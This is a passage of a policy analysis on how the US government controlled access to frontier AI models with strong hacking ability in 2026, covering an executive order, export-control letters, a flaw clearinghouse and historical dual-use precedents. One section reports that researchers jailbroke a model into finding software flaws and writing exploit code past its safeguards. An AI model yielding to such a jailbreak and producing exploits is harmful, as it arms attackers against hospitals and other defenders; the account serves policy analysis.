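| 30 June | Lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Third letter, with conditions |
| 14 July | Launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws | Executive Order 14409 |
| August | Completes a testing framework but does not publish it | Executive Order 14409 |
| 29 September | Signs an accord with AI companies | Voluntary commitments |

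### From an objection to an executive order

In April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official who confirmed that the administration disagreed with the plan. It objected partly for security reasons and partly, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, because David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in early June, so the objection at most delayed the expansion.

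Officials were meanwhile drafting an executive order. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, while some in the industry argued for 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

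Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing".

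The AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If defenders had to wait 30 days for a model, they would lose between a seventh and a quarter of that head start. If they had to wait 90 days, they would lose between about two-fifths and three-quarters of it. The loss is smaller if officials test the model while the developer is still finishing it.

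The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' own programmes reached these defenders last. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it is unclear how the government would pay for the help.

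### The June cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. It had tested Fable with the government beforehand. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said Anthropic had received approval to release it.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

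Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The worry was reasonable in principle, because a jailbreak that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the general public something close to Mythos.

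The jailbreak did much less than that. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from China, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Stamos says in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) that "pretty much nobody" in the security industry saw a factual basis for the order.

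Officials may have known more than they revealed. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the order to concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The public cannot check that evaluation. On the public evidence, the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

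### Whether using a model is an export

When a programmer in Toronto types a question into Fable, a server in Virginia may send back the answer. The Commerce Department can require a licence for that answer if it counts as an export, but probably has no power over it if it counts as a service.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

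Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the risk of diversion had some factual basis, given how well the models were reported to hack, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk as grounds against every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software over the internet is not an export if they receive neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

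Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. A foreign company can put millions of questions to a model and use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation, so giving it access could amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because a patient person can also work out a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the essay is right, the department could stop Anthropic from sending the model's weights abroad but not from answering the programmer in Toronto.

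On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, which gave the courts a chance to rule on it. A week later the department lifted the controls but kept the right to bring them back, so whether the order was legal still matters.

### Lists, requests and green lights

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on a list attached to a second letter. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 organisations, among them large companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could use the model too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

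Fable remained unavailable despite its far stronger safeguards, because officials could check a hundred organisations one by one but could not do the same for the public.

OpenAI announced the same day that it would offer GPT-5.6 only to about 20 customers approved by the administration. It had planned an open launch and did not think the model crossed the company's risk threshold, but it agreed to the government's request to limit access. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" for a wide release, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

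The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for current and future models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models, computing power and help from its own staff. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the dispute still inconveniences ordinary programmers.

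### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the executive order called for. Its job is to coordinate who scans what, confirm the flaws, decide which matter most and help distribute the patches. It is also meant to prevent duplicate reports. If Microsoft, a hospital supplier and a government agency all search the same free software library with strong models, the two volunteers who maintain it may receive three reports of one flaw. The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July with the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and said that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in reports.

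A clearinghouse could reduce maintainers' workload if it filters out duplicate reports and false alarms first, but it would help less with the shortage of people to write and install patches. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the government did not name its private partners and explained little about how the system works.

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources described Gold Eagle as the central body that would choose the companies. The change means that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's Daybreak list need government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

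The White House denied this. An official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies. According to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised the story, the official also said that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The order's text supports the White House at least on Gold Eagle, since it covers the clearinghouse and access to models in separate sections. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) also treats the two as separate. CNBC's source may have confused two projects that involve many of the same officials.

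The events of June support CNBC's account on the larger question. Officials had kept a list of permitted Mythos users and approved OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6. Both accounts could be literally true if no rule requires a company to submit its list but every company expects trouble if it doesn't. Kessler came close to saying so in July, when he was asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate. He answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). Since October, Anthropic and the government have openly and jointly reviewed applicants for the top tier of access.

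### A secret framework and a public accord

On 4 August, officials went through the testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The companies accepted it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are.

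The government has much less reason to keep secret its rules on who may become a trusted partner than to keep its tests secret. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them. A small testing firm can read Anthropic's requirements and learn that it needs a certificate or a CVE entry, but it had no such document for the government's list. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

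The accord that Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September deals with the companies' internal controls. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

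Anthropic's tiers and the government's list restrict customers, but the developer's own staff can use the unrestricted model. An auditor who could inspect records of staff use might discover an engineer secretly collecting exploits. Whether auditors can see those records will depend on the standards and on what the companies agree to show them. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may not choose the strictest one.

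### Why a government might decide better

A developer can see what its users type but knows little about what foreign intelligence services are planning. For example, a spy agency might know that the owner of a respectable-looking testing firm applying for access works for a hostile state. Anthropic's identity checks would probably miss this, and the agency might be unable to tell Anthropic how it knows. Kessler stressed that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of the risks. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which few people would leave to private companies. The comparison exaggerates what models have done so far, but it explains why officials think they should have a say.

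Governments also have a better claim to make decisions that affect everyone, which partly answers Schneier's complaint that the public had no say in Anthropic's choices. Voters can at least remove a government, and legislators can question its officials in public, as they questioned Kessler. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. While protesting the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

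The state also has stronger means of enforcement. A developer can only close an account, while the state can search a house, seize computers and imprison people. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. The state can also bind all American developers at once, whereas a company that holds back a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival. A single public list would also stop dishonest applicants from trying one company after another.

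This power does not extend abroad, so the US government cannot recall a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Stamos argued that restricting Fable while comparable abilities were available from China was "about the dumbest thing" an administration that wanted to win the race could do. His argument is stronger for public models like Fable than for Mythos 5, which was still well ahead of the open-weight models at writing exploits.

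### Secrecy, favour and punishment

Critics most often object to how the government has acted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to hide the August framework "baffling" and wrote that the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that the June letter had not gone through the review by other departments that export licence applications normally get, and said that it did not have to.

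Secret lists make favouritism hard to detect. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family had invested. Glasswing's launch partners are public, so a bank that was left out can see that JPMorganChase was included and complain. If the government keeps its list secret, a company left off it can't tell whether it has grounds to complain. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the June arrangements as "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

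More evidence supports the fear of punishment, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. Talks over how the Pentagon could use Claude had broken down early in the year. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. The day after the June cut-off, Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of recklessness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

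Hostility toward Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions, since it also restricted OpenAI, with which it had a better relationship, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. However, the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic an order three days after a launch that officials had reportedly approved. A company in Anthropic's position can't tell whether the government sees it as a security risk or an opponent, and that uncertainty alone may make it and its competitors more obedient.

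Officials who control the release of AI models could use that power to control speech. Conner worries that they might secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics before they let a company release it. The administration had already issued an order against "woke AI". Legion LegalTech argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The argument may fail because that protection is in a different law from the one the Commerce Department used. Even if it fails, a rule about hacking ability gives officials no reason to ask what a model says about an election, and publishing the rule would make such a demand easier to spot.

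### A gatekeeper that also breaks in

Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour some users, but the US government, unlike Anthropic, runs an intelligence service. Under the June order, the government may be the first outsider to have access to each new model. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

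Suppose NSA specialists use their 30 days with a new model to search software that foreign ministries use, and they find fifty flaws. American hospitals use some of the same software. The agency could report all fifty flaws to Gold Eagle, or it could keep the best five secret for spying, which would leave the hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds those flaws. If companies patch the flaws that agencies already rely on, as Blank predicts, the agency would be more tempted to keep the five.

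The executive order anticipates limits on how the government may use the models it borrows but leaves the details to the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a specialist assigned to test a model may also save the exploits it produces. Gold Eagle, which the Treasury set up in consultation with the NSA, raises a similar problem because it gathers reports of unfixed flaws. Those reports would be very useful to a spy agency, and the Congressional Research Service warns that hostile hackers might target them too.

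No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused early access or taken flaws from Gold Eagle. But on Pettit's account, the agency would still dominate others if it could do either and nobody outside could stop it. CISA, whose job is defence, could run the tests and the clearinghouse without the NSA. That would mean losing some expertise, because the people best able to judge whether a model can break into a hardened network are mostly those who break into such networks professionally.

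### Countries outside the United States

eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Glasswing had expanded to more than 15 countries. The June cut-off came soon afterward.

Suppose one of the new members is a Danish company whose software runs hospital scanners. It starts searching its code with Mythos 5 on Wednesday 10 June, and by Friday it has found forty possible flaws and checked six. On Saturday morning it loses access to the model. Its programmers can fix those six and continue with one of Anthropic's older models, which the order does not affect. On 26 June more than 100 American organisations, perhaps including a competitor, get Mythos 5 back, but the Danish company does not. When the controls end on 30 June, Anthropic is still working with the US government to restore access for its international partners. The company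 has done nothing wrong, and no Danish official has had any part in the decision.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed AI of its own. Building a model as good as Mythos would be expensive and take years. Anyone in Europe can already gain a kind of independence more cheaply by running a strong Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which Washington cannot switch off. If access to American models seems unreliable, allied defenders have a reason to build their security work around Chinese ones, which is presumably the opposite of what the Commerce Department wanted.

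The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make developers restrict or withdraw general-purpose models that pose serious risks in Europe, and to fine developers that refuse. These powers could keep a dangerous model out of the European market, but they cannot make an American company supply a useful model to Europe or make the US government allow it.

Britain has built more capacity to test AI models than most countries. Its AI Security Institute tests leading American models, helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and assessed Kimi K3 together with American testers. British ministers can therefore learn what a new model can do without relying on its developer's word. But the institute depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models, and testing a model does not give British hospitals the use of it. Much like any other outsider, the Bank of England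 had to ask Anthropic to include British banks among those with access.

Allied governments have cooperated more on handling security flaws than on access to AI models. On 15 July, the day after the Gold Eagle launch, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Cooperation on disclosure can help even countries that never get access to the models.

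Foreign members also have to trust the United States with what they find. Anthropic's records of their work may describe unpatched flaws in a foreign bank or ministry, and the company must obey American orders. After the June dispute, it promised to tell the US government about significant misuse. A government that fears American spying might reasonably prefer to run a weaker model on its own machines. A country that can neither afford the hardware nor get onto an access list has to rely on the patches that others choose to share.

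## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Governments tried to control dangerous but useful technologies long before AI models could find software flaws. Supporters of strict limits on these models often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, while opponents of limits often cite encryption. How far a precedent applies depends on which part of the technology is scarce, how easily people can copy it, whether anyone can detect its use, whether defenders need it too, and who decides who may use it.

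### Nuclear weapons

A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on that difficulty. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had all tested a nuclear device before 1967. Article I forbids them to hand weapons to anyone or to help other states make them (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Every other member promises never to acquire any.

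In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations to bombs. States declare how much they have, and inspectors measure it and install cameras and seals.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped. It has not stopped the most determined governments. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty's main drawback is a lasting inequality. The five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states agreed to negotiate disarmament, but they still have their arsenals more than half a century after it took effect, and the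 states that gave up the option cannot force them to disarm.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the commission that regulates American nuclear plants. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that others can't get elsewhere, and AI has no such ingredient.

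Advanced computer chips are AI's closest parallel to nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that both have good and harmful uses, are expensive, can be counted by inspectors, and come from only a few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty on this basis, under which members would restrict other states' access to the most advanced chips. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers already get these chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

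Controlling chips could still help limit who trains a model like Mythos, but it is a poor way to limit who uses one. Every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it any number of times. Echo's search with the open-weight GLM-5.3 cost only about $22, and no inspector could pick out a job that small from a data centre's ordinary work.

AI Frontiers also points out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, while the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. This fits the evidence on rediscovery and rival models. Competitors matched or surpassed Mythos Preview within months of its announcement.

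The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on defence. When almost everyone is denied nuclear weapons, the states that go without lose little protection. But a hospital can protect its patients' records by searching its software for flaws with the same model an attacker would use, so denying the model to almost everyone leaves many flaws unfixed.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model is less direct, because somebody else has to misuse it. Gibbons notes that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that no single executive or engineer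 could switch off its model's filters.

### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. He faxed a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory, and the supplier sent the vials. Staff became suspicious only because he called to complain about the delay. Police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. No American law prohibited Harris from having them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015).

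Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From 1997, laboratories that sent or received these agents had to register, but laboratories that only kept anthrax they already had did not. This gap became obvious in 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people, killing five of them. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, and the list it got was probably incomplete.

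Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 covered possession as well as transfer. An organisation must now register with the US health or agriculture department, name everyone who needs access, meet security standards and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person's records. The law denies access to several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives and citizens of certain countries who are not permanent residents.

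According to its annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program covered 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. During the year it carried out 196 inspections, granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. The most common reason, in seven of the 18 cases, was that the person was in the country unlawfully. The programme's checks, like Anthropic's identity checks, can't reveal what someone with a clean record intends to do.

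The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, mailed the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks, though he died before any trial. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* argues from this case that laboratories need strict background checks and continuing training for people who already have access. For an AI developer, the comparable risk is a trusted engineer who works with the unfiltered model every day.

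Since the programme began in 2003, no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from working with these agents, and there are no reports of this work making members of the public ill. This is a good safety record, but it is weak evidence that the programme prevents attacks, which were also very rare before it existed.

The rules made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and reported in 2010 that each paper took roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before. They also found that the field had grown because the government spent so much more on it. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people in 2012, well above the 2024 totals. Some of the decline may reflect changes to the list of agents, but the rules also give a laboratory that uses a listed agent only occasionally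 a good reason to give it up.

Anthropic's tiers closely resemble this programme. Both have approved organisations, named users, security rules and more checks for more dangerous work. But Congress told officials to keep the germs available for legitimate research and education, while no law obliges Anthropic to keep its model available to honest security researchers, such as a firm that tests a hospital's systems.

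The programme also depends on physical material that can be locked in a freezer. This control is imperfect because many of these germs live in nature. The law had to specify that having a plague-infected rat in the garden does not count as possessing a biological agent. A skilled microbiologist might still isolate the bacterium from the rat, much as a second researcher can rediscover a security flaw that someone else is keeping secret.

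### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the US government had to deal with dangerous information, which could not be locked away like a virus sample. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each identified mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. They had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The NSABB, an official advisory board on biosecurity, recommended leaving out the methods and other details.

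The board could not order anyone to do this. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, called the recommendation "unprecedented" and said that public health researchers needed the full details, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The journals and scientists nevertheless agreed to wait, and flu researchers paused similar experiments. Officials hoped to set up a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need, but nobody built one in time. Such a system would have required officials to decide which of the world's flu laboratories to trust, and to keep any of them from leaking the details.

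In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers, the board reversed its position. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB, 2012). The director of the NIH, the main US agency for medical research, agreed that the details would help people watch for dangerous strains and did not appear to enable direct misuse. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka explains that flu viruses already in circulation needed very few further mutations to spread this way. People monitoring birds therefore had to know which mutations to look for.

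Both papers appeared by the end of June. The delay lasted about half a year, close to the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones in hacking ability. The six dissenting votes show that experts who had read the same paper disagreed about whether it was safe to publish. Their disagreement mattered because nobody could take the paper back once it was published. A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back either.

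American law is much stricter about nuclear secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified by default. The government could not easily have applied such a rule to bird flu, because the vaccine makers and poultry monitors who needed the information were scattered around the world, just as the people who maintain software are.

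### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as largely the NSA's business until the 1970s. Then businesses began to need it, and after the web arrived, so did anyone who paid by card online. Until 1996 the US government still classed it as a munition and strictly limited what companies could export.

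The limits applied to the length of the key. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Companies could readily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used the idle computers at his institute to break a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possible values, so the same machines would have needed up to about 1,400 years. No one had anywhere near enough computing power to break the 128-bit keys in the version Netscape sold to Americans.

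Export controls on encryption relied on keeping foreigners from getting something that anyone could copy. Encryption is also mathematics, and many countries have good mathematicians. Supporters of PGP, a popular American program for encrypting email, got round the rules by printing its source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanning the pages back into computers in Europe. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) remembers buying a T-shirt in Sri Lanka printed with the full code of a cipher. Programmers in Germany had written that version, but the US government would have treated the code as a weapon if they had written it in the United States.

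American officials offered a compromise called key recovery or key escrow, in which someone would keep a copy of each encryption key for the police. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, the evidence against such schemes was overwhelming by 1997. One objection was that a store of everybody's keys would attract thieves, as a developer's list of unfixed flaws might today.

The government then loosened the controls in stages. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit encryption products, and for stronger ones sent to certain users, such as insurance companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most users outside terrorist countries, after a technical review. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the final rules, in January 2000, were looser still because companies and privacy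 groups had objected to the first draft.

The government faced several pressures at once. American companies were losing customers to foreign competitors, and Congress was considering bills to remove the limits. Richman (2026), in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, credits a graduate student, a junior lawyer and a young digital rights group that sued the government. The student, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program, and in May 1999 an appeals court ruled that making him get a licence first violated his freedom of speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but by then the government was rewriting its rules.

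The export controls on encryption caused harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that they could trick many websites and browsers into using the old, deliberately weak export keys, because programmers had never removed support for them. By then people had been using the web for banking and medical records for years.

Weeraman sees the same doctrine in the June 2026 order that stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's new models. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that controls on digital goods have historically worked far less well than controls on physical ones. This is a strong argument against controlling open-weight models, which can be copied as easily as the code on the T-shirt, but a much weaker one against controlling a model that stays on its developer's servers, since a foreign customer never gets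 a copy to pass on.

Encryption is also more defensive than an AI model that finds security flaws. Criminals use encryption to hide messages and lock their victims' files, but it doesn't help them find a way into a hospital's network, whereas an unrestricted model does. The case for giving everyone encryption therefore doesn't automatically apply to the model, even though defenders badly need both.

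### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries, tried to control exports of programs made for breaking into computers. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control and write the rules into their own laws. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the arrangement is not binding and relies on transparency and peer pressure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls the 2013 change the closest precedent for several countries jointly controlling exports of a category of software.

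The countries wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that extracts data or makes the computer run somebody else's instructions. They listed the systems that create, deliver or control such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

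Unfortunately, the definition describes what an exploit does, regardless of who writes it. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, security researchers saw that it could cover much of their daily work. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's hospital scanner and works out how to exploit it. Under the draft, the researcher might have needed a licence to send the exploit to the company, and the scanner would have stayed vulnerable in the meantime. An American company might even have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with its own engineers abroad. Google warned that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and did not put the draft into force.

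The United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who served on the American expert group, recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it took years of negotiations to win exemptions for defensive work. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt sharing technology for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022 with a further exception that lets companies send most security tools to most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover certain foreign governments, or cases where the exporter has reason to know that the recipient will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

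The final rule is better than the draft because it depends more on who receives the software and for what purpose. No one can tell from the software alone whether a tester or a thief will use it, and AI companies have the same problem with their filters. But a workable American rule came more than eight years after the first definition. At the pace of AI development in 2026, a model's abilities will spread widely long before negotiators finish a definition.

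The export controls had some effect. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a company that had sold spyware to governments with poor human rights records. Licensing works reasonably well for controlling a company with an office, a catalogue and a few hundred customers, but it does little to stop somebody from emailing an exploit.

Moussouris thinks the June 2026 order repeated the original mistake. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she and 41 other security professionals call for an end to the controls, arguing that other models had comparable abilities and that the controls would hurt only defenders. The Wassenaar experience supports their point about defenders well. But they went too far if they meant that the models they named, including Anthropic's Opus, could write exploits as well as Mythos, because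 Opus 4.6 hardly ever managed to write one in Anthropic's Firefox test.

### Flaws that governments keep secret

Governments also have to decide whether to report the flaws they find, so that suppliers can fix them, or keep them for spying. In the United States, officials decide this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation. The other agencies have five business days to claim an interest and say whether they agree. If they cannot agree, a review board votes. The board includes the departments of Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, and the CIA. According to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, nobody from the private sector sits on it. The NSA, which perhaps has the most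 to gain from secrecy, provides the secretariat.

The board considers how many people use the product and how badly an attack would hurt them, how valuable the flaw is for spying or police work, and how disclosure would affect relations with companies and with other countries. The charter sets no formula for comparing these, and it allows the government to keep flaws out of the review if it has promised a partner or seller to keep them secret. In 2016 the FBI bought a method for opening a dead gunman's iPhone but did not submit it for review, because the purchase did not include the details of how the method worked.

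The government published the charter because NSA attack tools had leaked. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that technology experts demanded more openness after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tools. One tool exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the tool leaked in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. Many trusts had not installed the patch, which they could have had years earlier if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

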